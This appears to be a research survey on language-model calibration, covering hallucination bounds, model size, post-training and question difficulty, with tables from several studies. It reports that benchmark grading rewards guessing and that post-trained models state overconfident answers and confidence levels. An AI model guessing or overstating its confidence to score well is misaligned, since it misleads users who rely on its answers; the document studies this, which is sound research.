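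Strictly, the theory predicts calibration only on the distribution of text the model trained on, and no developer trains a model on GSM8K alone. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data is so large and varied that a base model should behave as if it had trained on each of their datasets. Their results are consistent with this, but the prompts also helped, because the five solved examples in each showed the model what kind of text to continue.

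A second difficulty is that the loss rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If 80% of the passages that answer some question repeat a misconception, a model that fits them perfectly will give the misconception 80% of its probability. Its probabilities then match how often people write each answer, but it is badly overconfident in the false one. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their prediction to fail on, for example, TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

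Good calibration on SimpleQA doesn't settle how base models behave on hard questions in general. Many SimpleQA questions are hard because they concern obscure facts, and a model trained on little text about a fact has no basis for favouring one wrong answer. Questions about common misconceptions are hard because the wrong answer appears many times in the training data. Trick questions can be hard because they closely resemble more familiar questions with different answers, as with "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?"

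Long answers are another gap. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long-form scientific questions, treats it as an open question whether calibration by meaning extends to problems with many dependent steps.

### Why a calibrated model still makes mistakes

Calibration does not prevent errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model that fits its training text well must sometimes produce falsehoods, even if the text contains none.

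Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. The model has learned from other biographies that people have birthdays, but nothing in the text favors a particular date, so it gives each one a probability of about 1/365. Whatever date it writes is almost certainly wrong, but the model is well calibrated because its sampling confidence, also about 1/365, matches its chance of being right. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Someone who asked only once would see a definite date, with no sign that the next attempt would produce a different one.

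The general proof uses the model as a classifier. Take a collection of statements, half of them drawn from the training text and half chosen at random from the plausible errors, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Here |E| is the number of plausible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

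If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the misclassification rate is close to one half and the model will be wrong almost every time it states a birthday. The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration that compares how often the model's own text passes the probability threshold with how often the training text does. If the two differ, the model could lower its loss by scaling some probabilities up or down, which is the same kind of easy gain that Nakkiran and colleagues rely on. But δ is measured at only one threshold, so a small δ is a weaker requirement than a small ECE.

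For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive that the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts seen once matter because their number can be used to estimate how many facts were never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The exact bound subtracts several corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N) / √N for N training examples. This correction is 0.90 with 10,000 examples, which makes the bound useless, but about 0.015 with 100 million.

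Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and showed that a much stronger one is impossible. They described a calibrated procedure, useless as a practical language model, whose error rate is close to the bound. Such bounds are hard to check on a real model because the miscalibration term depends on a true distribution that researchers often cannot observe, as *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) notes.

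The bound for one-off facts does not depend on the number of parameters. A larger model still cannot work out a birthday that is missing from its training text. More data can help if it repeats facts that were rare before, but it may also add new facts that appear only once. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 bound becomes vacuous when the corpus is large enough.

Other errors occur because the model is poor at a task that has a pattern. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word as it reasons, got the right answer. Better models can avoid such mistakes. This suggests that as models get larger, many hard questions with learnable answers will become easy, and the questions that remain hard will increasingly be about rare facts.

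These results concern calibration in the sense of δ, a match between the model's text and its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this sense when they conclude in the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that a well-aligned model should be "poorly calibrated". A truthful model can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. For example, a model that declines every question about an unknown birthday, and answers the others correctly with full confidence, may fail the δ test, but its confidence matches its accuracy on every question it answers.

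### Training for something other than likelihood

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training that optimises something other than the likelihood of text. Supervised fine-tuning still optimises this likelihood, using cross-entropy on a narrower set of examples, but training on human preferences or on rewards for correct answers generally does not.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This pattern fits the theory, and size cannot explain it because all three models are the same size, but the evidence comes from a single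 model family. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also finds worse average calibration after instruction tuning, in six pairs of models.

Rewarding correct answers could harm calibration most on hard questions. This is an inference from simple arithmetic. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its chance is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours always giving the likelier answer, which raises sampling confidence to 100% and leaves the model 40 points overconfident. The overconfidence would be greater on harder questions, where the best available answer is less likely to be right.

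Real training may stop well short of this extreme, but many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident. In the settings where models were mostly overconfident, calibration error had little relation to accuracy beyond the ceiling of 1 − accuracy. Larger post-trained models may therefore have smaller calibration errors simply because they are right more often.

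Benchmarks also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.05, while declining to answer scores zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that declines when unsure. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes many more errors, because it answers almost everything. Developers who choose between models by accuracy will tend to favour the one that guesses.

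A model that guesses can still be calibrated if it reports a suitably low confidence, such as 5%. But right-or-wrong grading ignores reported confidence, so it gives developers no reason to make it accurate. The incentive to guess applies mainly to hard questions. A model that is 95% sure will usually answer under any sensible grading rule, but whether it answers at 5% depends on the rule.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

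They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions under equivalent rules. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but too few to avoid negative scores with penalties of 3 and 9 points. All four would have scored higher at those penalties by declining every question. The models were therefore right on less than 75% of the questions they answered when the threshold was 75%, and less than 90% when it was 90%.

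The researchers then had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated the penalty, the same method raised every model's score. Disagreement between the two answers still helped identify wrong answers, though the models had not used it enough when deciding whether to answer.

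## Calibration and size in models that have only been pretrained

Early evidence on model size came from image classifiers. In 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that ResNet, a large classifier, was worse calibrated than LeNet, a smaller and older one. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found instead that larger models were better calibrated among language models that answer questions.

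They studied T5, which learns from web text by filling in missing words, and UnifiedQA, which is T5 trained further on question-answering datasets. Only the T5 results therefore concern a purely pretrained model. For each multiple-choice question, they divided the probability of each option's text by the total for all the options. They compared versions with 3 and 11 billion parameters on a group of standard datasets and on a much harder set, where even the largest GPT-3 model had low to moderate accuracy.

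| Model | Questions | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 11B | ECE, 3B | ECE, 11B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 | Easier | 31% | 36% | 0.231 | 0.206 |
| T5 | Harder | 27% | 27% | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA | Easier | 77% | 82% | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| UnifiedQA | Harder | 44% | 48% | 0.222 | 0.175 |

The larger version was better calibrated in all four comparisons. But the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA model was much worse calibrated on the harder questions than the 3-billion-parameter model was on the easier ones. Size made very little difference to T5's accuracy or ECE on the harder set.

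Temperature scaling made the smaller model better calibrated than the larger one on hard questions, reversing their original ranking. The method divides a model's log probabilities by one constant, which flattens its confidence if the constant is above 1. Jiang and colleagues applied it to UnifiedQA models that they had first trained further to separate right options from wrong ones, and they chose the constant using other datasets. On the harder set, the ECE of the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.144 to 0.075, while that of the 11-billion-parameter model fell from 0.107 to 0.098. Part of the larger model's original advantage on hard questions may therefore have come from a better overall level of confidence, which a single constant can adjust, rather than from confidence that better matched the difficulty of each question.

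Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models differ from image classifiers because of the amount of training data. A large image classifier can exhaust a small dataset, whereas a large language model still has more text to learn from.

Two years later, the BIG-bench project (Srivastava et al.) analysed calibration on a much more varied collection of tasks. According to Kadavath and colleagues, it also found that calibration improved with model size. By default, BIG-bench requires a model to write out its chosen answer in full. Kadavath and colleagues reran the multiple-choice tasks with a letter for each option and asked only for the letter, which improved calibration.

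### Four sizes of one model

Kadavath and colleagues compared base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They left out smaller models, which did badly on many of the tests. Each prompt gave a question and its lettered options and ended with "Answer:". The researchers then read the probability the model assigned to each letter.

On BIG-bench, ECE fell as the models grew and when the prompt included five solved examples. The size trend also held in a true/false version of the tasks, and Kadavath and colleagues report that calibration improved with size in almost all cases. Earlier researchers had usually needed to adjust a language model's probabilities to get good calibration, but the largest model here was well calibrated without adjustment, as long as the format was right.

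Their ECE counts only the option that the model rates most probable, while their reliability diagrams include every option, which tends to make the model look better calibrated. Suppose a model gives its top option 70% and each of three others 10%, and the top option is right 60% of the time. The others are then right about 13% of the time on average, so the gap is 10 points for the top option and about 3 points for each of the others. ECE is 0.10 if we count only the top option and 0.05 if we count all four. Jiang and colleagues counted all the options, so their ECE values are not comparable with these.

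Later work only partly supports the size trend. The trend reappeared for some short written answers, as described below, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no significant effect of size when they measured base models' sampling confidence on open-ended questions.

### Hard tasks and hard questions

Kadavath and colleagues also plotted the ECE of each BIG-bench task against its accuracy and saw no noticeable correlation. Because tasks have different numbers of options, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. On a four-option task, 40% accuracy becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. If the models had been much worse calibrated on hard tasks, tasks with lower scores should have had higher ECE.

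The result is evidence against a large increase in calibration error on hard tasks, but it does not rule out a hard-easy effect. Because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, the plot could be flat even if the models were overconfident on hard tasks and equally underconfident on easy ones.

It is even weaker evidence about hard questions, because every task mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose two tasks each contain easy questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and hard questions, which it gets right 30% of the time. Suppose also that the model gives every question in a task the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on that task.

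| Task | Share easy | Accuracy and confidence | Gap on easy questions (points) | Gap on hard questions (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 78% | −12 | +48 |
| B | 20% | 42% | −48 | +12 |

ECE is zero on both tasks, so it doesn't correlate with task accuracy. Yet the model is overconfident on every hard question, and most overconfident in the task where hard questions are rare. A real model's confidence will vary within a task, but the ECE of a whole task cannot show whether it varies enough. The five solved examples in each prompt came from the same task as the question, so they may also have helped the models match their confidence to the task's average difficulty.

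LogiQA, a set of logical reasoning questions, gives more direct evidence. Kadavath and colleagues single it out as difficult for language models, but the large models were well calibrated on it. They were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA when answers are open-ended. The difference may be that lettered options show the model the true answer alongside the misconception.

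A model can also easily be well calibrated on a hard multiple-choice test, because when it cannot identify the answer it can spread its probability evenly over the options. This avoids overconfidence, but it depends on having a short list of options.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this dependence on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions from many subjects, by replacing the last option, D, with "none of the above". The new option was correct whenever the original D had been. Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt did not fix this.

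The usual multiple-choice format only requires the model to compare options. To choose "none of the above" correctly, the model has to give a low probability to every other option, which is closer to what it must do when it doesn't know the answer to an open question. The good calibration of large models on hard multiple-choice questions may therefore not carry over to questions without a list of answers. Including "none of the above" makes some questions ambiguous, but Kadavath and colleagues judge that it works for the vast majority of MMLU.

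In the true/false version of BIG-bench, the researchers showed the model either the correct answer or a randomly chosen wrong one and asked whether it was true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Users would be most likely to accept these judgments without checking. It isn't clear that hard questions caused the overconfidence, because random error in confidence can produce the same pattern, as it can in people.

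### Small models that look calibrated

On some hard tasks, size trends can mislead in the other direction. Kadavath and colleagues had the models write their own answers and then used P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. On grade-school mathematics, arithmetic and programming, the smaller models got almost every question wrong. They were well calibrated there only because they gave nearly all their answers a low chance of being true.

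Brier scores have the same problem, since a perfectly calibrated model can score worse when it is right half the time (0.25) than when it is right 2% of the time (about 0.02). Comparing models on very hard questions can therefore make small models look better than they are, or hide an improvement that comes with size.

P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones less well when the answers came from a larger model, whichever model evaluated them, because a small model's mistakes are easier to spot. Self-evaluation therefore gets harder as a model's answers improve, but larger models were still better at it in almost all cases. P(True) was reasonably calibrated only when the prompt included solved examples. When the prompt contained only the question and the proposed answer, P(True) tended to stay near 50%.

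### Predicting which questions a model can answer

P(True) can only be calculated for a proposed answer, so Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to estimate, from the question alone, whether they could answer it. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". Each model wrote 30 answers to every trivia question in the training set, and the target was the share that were correct, so 20 correct answers gave a target of 67%. The researchers added a new output for this number and trained the whole model to produce it. P(IK) therefore shows what a pretrained model can learn to report rather than what it reports without further training.

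On new trivia questions, the larger models' estimates were very well calibrated, and the smallest models' estimates were less so. To test transfer, the researchers took models whose P(IK) training had used only trivia and applied them to arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, where the model must supply a missing word in a story. AUROC generally rose with size on these tasks. Calibration also tended to improve, but it was often poor even for the 52-billion-parameter model, mostly because P(IK) was too low.

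The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, programming and LAMBADA together. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, was new to the model in both cases.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
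| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

With training only on trivia, P(IK) was good at separating the arithmetic questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its Brier score was poor. On LAMBADA, its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that the model would have got by reporting 50% every time.

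GSM8K was the hardest of the five tasks. Kadavath and colleagues ran this test only on the 52-billion-parameter model because the problems were so difficult, so they could not measure a trend with size. Training on four tasks improved the model's calibration on GSM8K but also changed it from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

P(IK) could reflect how hard a question is for any model, or what a particular model has learned. To separate these, the researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the 650 questions that only it got right and 41% on the 826 that only model B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. The estimates therefore depended slightly on what the particular model had learned, with differences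 of 5 and 7 points.

An estimate based mainly on how hard a question looks could still miss an ordinary-looking question about a fact that the model lacks.

### Longer answers

Most of these results concern answers that are a letter, a word or a single judgment. In *LITCAB*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) tested whether larger models are also better calibrated on longer answers. They assembled eight tasks with answers ranging from a phrase to a paragraph, and measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so that longer answers wouldn't score lower just for being longer. For paragraphs, they used GPT-3.5 to split the text into claims and gave each claim its own confidence. They then used GPT-4 to check the claims, against Wikipedia in two of the three paragraph tasks.

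They compared several open models, including Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 families. The models' ECE values, averaged over the tasks of each length, are below.

| Answer length | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase (3 tasks) | 0.136 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.109 |
| Sentence (2 tasks) | 0.114 | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| Paragraph (3 tasks) | 0.167 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.168 | 0.162 |

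In the LLaMA family, larger models were better calibrated on phrases but slightly worse on sentences and paragraphs. In the Llama 2 family, calibration improved a little with size at every length. Liu and colleagues tested only two or three sizes per family, so the evidence is limited. They also ran the 30-billion-parameter model at lower numerical precision to fit it on one processor, which may have affected its results.

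Even for phrases, the average hides opposite results on two tasks. LLaMA-30B got 47% of the more confident half of its answers right on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 46% on TriviaQA, so the two tasks were about equally hard by this measure. But between the 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter models, ECE rose from 0.144 to 0.169 on Natural Questions and fell from 0.137 to 0.052 on TriviaQA. Low accuracy on a task therefore doesn't determine how model size will affect calibration on it.

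The measure of confidence may also explain some of the trouble with longer answers. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence containing a one-token date. It gives the date a probability of 10% and each of the other nine tokens 95%. The geometric mean of these probabilities is (0.95⁹ × 0.10)^(1/10), or about 76%, even though the only token that decides whether the sentence is true has a probability of 10%. If the model wrote the date alone, its confidence would be 10%. A larger model that is better at predicting ordinary wording could raise this average without predicting the fact any better.

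GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.063 or less on all five tasks with phrase or sentence answers, lower than most of the larger models. But on Natural Questions, only 6% of the more confident half of its answers were correct. Like the smallest models in the study by Kadavath and colleagues, it could be well calibrated just by giving low confidence to answers that were almost always wrong.

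### A different kind of calibration for long text

Long text need not contain any answer to mark as right or wrong. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, therefore measured a different quantity. They compared a model's uncertainty while it writes with its loss on text that people wrote:

EntCE = entropy of the model's own text − log loss on human text

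Entropy and log loss are both averages of −log(probability) per token. Entropy is measured on text the model generates, and log loss on human text. If the entropy is 2.5 and the log loss is 2.3, EntCE is 0.2, which means the model predicts its own text less well than human text. Generated text tends to become incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

Base models generally have too much entropy when they generate text. It starts close to their log loss and rises as the text gets longer. During pretraining, a model always continues human text, but when it generates, it has to continue its own. An odd word early on creates a context unlike those in the training data, which makes further odd words more likely.

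Cao and colleagues explain the effect of scale with a simple theoretical model. Suppose that the probability of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, where a smaller α means that rare tokens make up more of the text. A model sees m tokens in training. If it later generates a token that it saw only once, it loses the thread and its entropy jumps. The chance of generating such a token at each step is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), which gives

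log EntCE = (1/α − 1) log m + C

where C is a constant. This uses the same idea as the bound of Kalai and colleagues, which also depends on how much of the training data appears only once.

For a set of human-written stories, α is about 1.11, so the exponent is 1/1.11 − 1, or about −0.10. Training on ten times as many tokens would leave 79% of the error, and cutting the error to a tenth would take about 10 billion times as many tokens. For computer code, α is 1.5 and the exponent is about −0.33, so ten times the data would leave 46% of the error and a tenfold cut would take 1,000 times the data. The formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary and strictly requires α to be above 1. For Wikipedia text, α is 0.92, which is outside that range and gives a slightly positive exponent.

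Cao and colleagues tested these predictions on base models from four families, with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. They used parameter count as a proxy for m, assuming that developers scale up models and data together. In the two older families, the measured exponents were about 0 for stories and Wikipedia and −0.2 for code. In the two newer families, they were about −0.13 for stories and Wikipedia and −0.35 for code. At the newer rates, a model with 72 billion parameters would have about half the error of one with 0.5 billion on stories and Wikipedia, and less than a fifth of the error on code. The general pattern matches the theory, although three datasets are too few to establish the link with α.

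These results are consistent with the finding that larger models are better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, because they concern whole passages instead of correct answers, and the error is too much uncertainty rather than too little. They also show that one kind of calibration can improve much more slowly with size than another. A model that is well calibrated on lettered options may still drift when it writes several paragraphs.

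### Errors that lead to more errors

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that larger models' long answers deteriorate faster. The study is not evidence about base models, because its Llama and OLMo models are Instruct versions and Chakrabarti ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode turned off, which implies that they were post-trained too. It also measures unsupported claims rather than calibration. It is still relevant here because it examines how reliability within a long answer changes as model size increases.

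The models wrote biographies and other factual text, and a version of Claude with web search checked most of the claims. The main measure is the increase in the rate of unsupported claims from the start of an answer to the end, divided by the rate at the start. A straight-line fit to the Qwen3 models' biographies gives these results.

| Model | Unsupported at start | Increase by the end (points) | Increase relative to start |
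| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 90.4% | 2.7 | 3% |
| 1.7B | 82.5% | 7.1 | 9% |
| 4B | 56.6% | 24.3 | 43% |
| 8B | 40.6% | 17.7 | 44% |
| 14B | 21.7% | 15.2 | 70% |
| 32B | 20.3% | 22.3 | 110% |

The relative increase grows steadily with size, but from 4 billion parameters upward the increase in percentage points does not. The relative increase still grows because Chakrabarti divides by the starting rate, which falls as models get larger. The smallest model could hardly get worse, since 90% of its opening claims were already unsupported. At the end of an answer, the fitted rate of unsupported claims is about 81% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 43% for the 32-billion-parameter model, so the larger model is more reliable throughout.

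A second measure has a similar weakness. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, Chakrabarti compared the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported one with the chance after a supported one. The ratio of these chances rose from 1.08 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model (80% and 74%) to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model (50% and 29%). But the difference between them was already 20 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and stayed at 21 points in the 4-billion and 8-billion models.

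The study also measured semantic entropy, which is how much repeated samples differ in meaning. A high value suggests that the model is unsure. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in a run, so later errors in an answer may look more certain than the first. The absolute drop was about the same in all four model sizes tested, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

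### Recent work on size and calibration

A short search in December 2026 found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reports ECE by question difficulty for base models of several sizes. Such a comparison looks feasible, because several open model families include base models in many sizes, and Kordi and colleagues have shown how to estimate the difficulty of individual questions from the results of thousands of models.

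*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tests publicly available models for calibration error by fitting a correction to their predicted probabilities and measuring how much it reduces average log loss on new text. If the loss falls by 0.02, the model's calibration error was at least 0.02 in the same units. A small reduction doesn't prove that the error is small, even if the average is measured more precisely, because a better correction might have reduced the loss further.

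The correction uses only the model's prediction, not the text that led to it. Like the confidence-based adjustments in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, it therefore cannot detect when underconfidence on easy questions cancels out overconfidence on hard ones.

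## Experiments that vary difficulty and record confidence

The studies of base models mostly measured calibration over whole benchmarks, which can hide how well calibrated the models are on hard questions. Other studies have compared confidence on easier and harder questions. Most of these asked models to state their confidence, and nearly all tested post-trained assistants, so a difference between two models may come from post-training as well as from size.

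### Confidence on six question sets

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and six are chat models. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. They kept only the questions that got a usable response from every model.

On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, so they were overconfident by 9 points. The table gives the averages for each question set across the 11 models.

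| Question set | Task | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ | Science questions, four options | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading questions from a US college entrance exam | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True/false trivia | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a US law school entrance exam | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
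| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |

In HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the prompt gives the model an answer, describes it as the model's own, and asks for the probability that it is correct. About half of these answers are false by design, so the 52% does not measure difficulty.

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles. They were slightly more confident on the puzzles than on the reading questions, even though they answered 59% of the puzzles and 94% of the reading questions correctly.

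The 59% figure is misleading because four models solved at least 95% of the puzzles and the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. The four ranged from 15 points underconfident to 4 points overconfident, while the seven were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. Severe overconfidence appeared only in the models for which the puzzles were hard.

Two of the chat models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They are the only pair in the study that comes from one family and has disclosed sizes.

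| Question set | Confidence, 8B | Confidence, 70B | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Overconfidence, 8B (points) | Overconfidence, 70B (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ | 95% | 95% | 91% | 95% | +3 | −1 |
| SAT-EN | 86% | 86% | 84% | 92% | +2 | −6 |
| BoolQ | 86% | 91% | 69% | 79% | +17 | +12 |
| LSAT-AR | 89% | 90% | 34% | 38% | +55 | +51 |

The larger model was less overconfident on all four sets entirely because it got more answers right. Its confidence was no lower on any of them. It solved only four more logic puzzles than the smaller model, so its overconfidence on those stayed above 50 points.

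HaluEval is an exception. Every model has the same accuracy on it, 52%, and the larger Llama's average confidence was 64%, compared with 71% for the smaller one. The larger model was therefore somewhat less overconfident about answers supplied in the prompt, but not about answers it had generated itself.

### Predicting age at death

LifeEval, the age-at-death test introduced earlier, varies difficulty within a single task. In one prompt, the model has to estimate the age at death of an American man who has lived at least 25 years, and the probability that this estimate is within 5 years of the truth.

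Suppose the model answers 78, with 35% confidence. The researchers use US life tables to calculate the chance that a man who is alive at 25 dies between the ages of 73 and 83:

chance = Σ P(alive at age k | alive at 25) × P(dies at age k | alive at age k), for k from 73 to 83

The chance that an answer is correct replaces a right-or-wrong mark. If that chance is 30% and the model's confidence is 35%, the model is 5 points overconfident. With this method, neither accuracy nor difficulty depends on luck in a small sample of answers. Such luck is a problem in most studies of the hard-easy effect.

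With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. From the hardest margin to the easiest, the true chance rose by 82 percentage points and confidence by 46. Michael and colleagues explain this with the statistical account described earlier, in which difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence.

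To compare models, they fitted a straight line to overconfidence against difficulty. A model that always makes the best possible guess has an accuracy of 1 − difficulty, so

overconfidence = confidence − 1 + difficulty

A model that gives the same confidence to every question has a slope of 1, because each extra point of difficulty adds a point of overconfidence. A slope of 0 means confidence falls by as much as difficulty rises.

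| Model | Slope | Mean confidence | Mean true chance | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.142 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.87 | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 |
| Average of six chat models | 0.73 | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.17 | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 |

The best possible guesses would average 56.8%. Every model except the smaller Llama averaged between 53% and 55%, so the models differed far more in confidence than in the quality of their guesses.

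Difficulty had little effect on either Llama model's confidence. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, confidence fell by about 1.3 points in the 70-billion-parameter model and about 0.6 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model was slightly more sensitive to difficulty but had the higher ECE, because its confidence averaged 12 points higher while its guesses were only 5 points more accurate.

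The fitted lines also suggest that the larger model was no less overconfident than the smaller one on LifeEval's hardest questions. At a difficulty of 90%, about that of the questions with a 1-year margin, the lines give rough estimates of 59 points of overconfidence for the larger model and 56 for the smaller.

The difference between chat and reasoning models was much larger. Size alone cannot explain this gap, because the two groups also differ in developer, release date and training. A later section covers why reasoning models differ.

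Memory might explain some of it, since the life tables are public and a model that had memorized them could recall the right confidence. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to search the models' written reasoning for signs of such recall. They found strong evidence in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% from OpenAI's o3, but in less than 1% from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Those two Claude models still had slopes of only 0.18 and 0.33, well below the chat average, so memory of the tables is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

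The same check weakens the comparison between the two Llama models. On responses with no sign of memorized figures, their slopes were 0.90 and 0.88, and the larger model had the lower ECE, 0.093 against 0.116. But the larger model's remaining questions were much easier, with an average true chance of 66% compared with 49%. Which model has the lower ECE therefore depends on which questions are included, and their slopes differ little either way.

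### Unpredictable outcomes and missing knowledge

A model can be well calibrated on LifeEval, where the difficulty is visible in the prompt, and still be poorly calibrated when it lacks a fact or has not noticed a mistake in its own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 were underconfident by 1 and 4 points on LifeEval, but overconfident by 39 and 26 points on the logic puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4 also gave the supplied HaluEval answers an average confidence of 96%, although nearly half of them were false.

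Missing knowledge mattered more in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which asked 11 models to estimate statistics such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious, and to give a range that was 95% likely to contain the true value. The researchers calculated the true values from raw survey data, so most of the exact figures had not been published.

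The ranges should have contained the truth 95% of the time but did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models did better, though their sizes are undisclosed and product tier is used as a proxy. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the truth 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference was smaller in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, with 20.0% for the larger model and 14.8% for the smaller one.

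More accurate estimates may account for much of this advantage. Claude Opus 4.5's typical error was about 23% of the true value, compared with about 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a range of the same relative width would contain the true value more often. Even so, more than half of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% confidence ranges missed the true value.

### School, college and expert questions

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) varied difficulty by educational level in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They took high-school and college questions in physics, chemistry and biology from MMLU, and expert questions in the same subjects from GPQA, a set written by people who had a PhD or were studying for one.

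Calibration was very poor on the expert questions. When the researchers asked Llama 3 70B for an answer and a confidence together, its ECE was 0.470 on expert physics, where it got 35% right, and 0.507 on expert chemistry, where it got 31% right. In both high-school and college biology, it got 90% right and its ECE was about 0.02 or less. The model's accuracy was therefore a better guide to its calibration than the level of the course.

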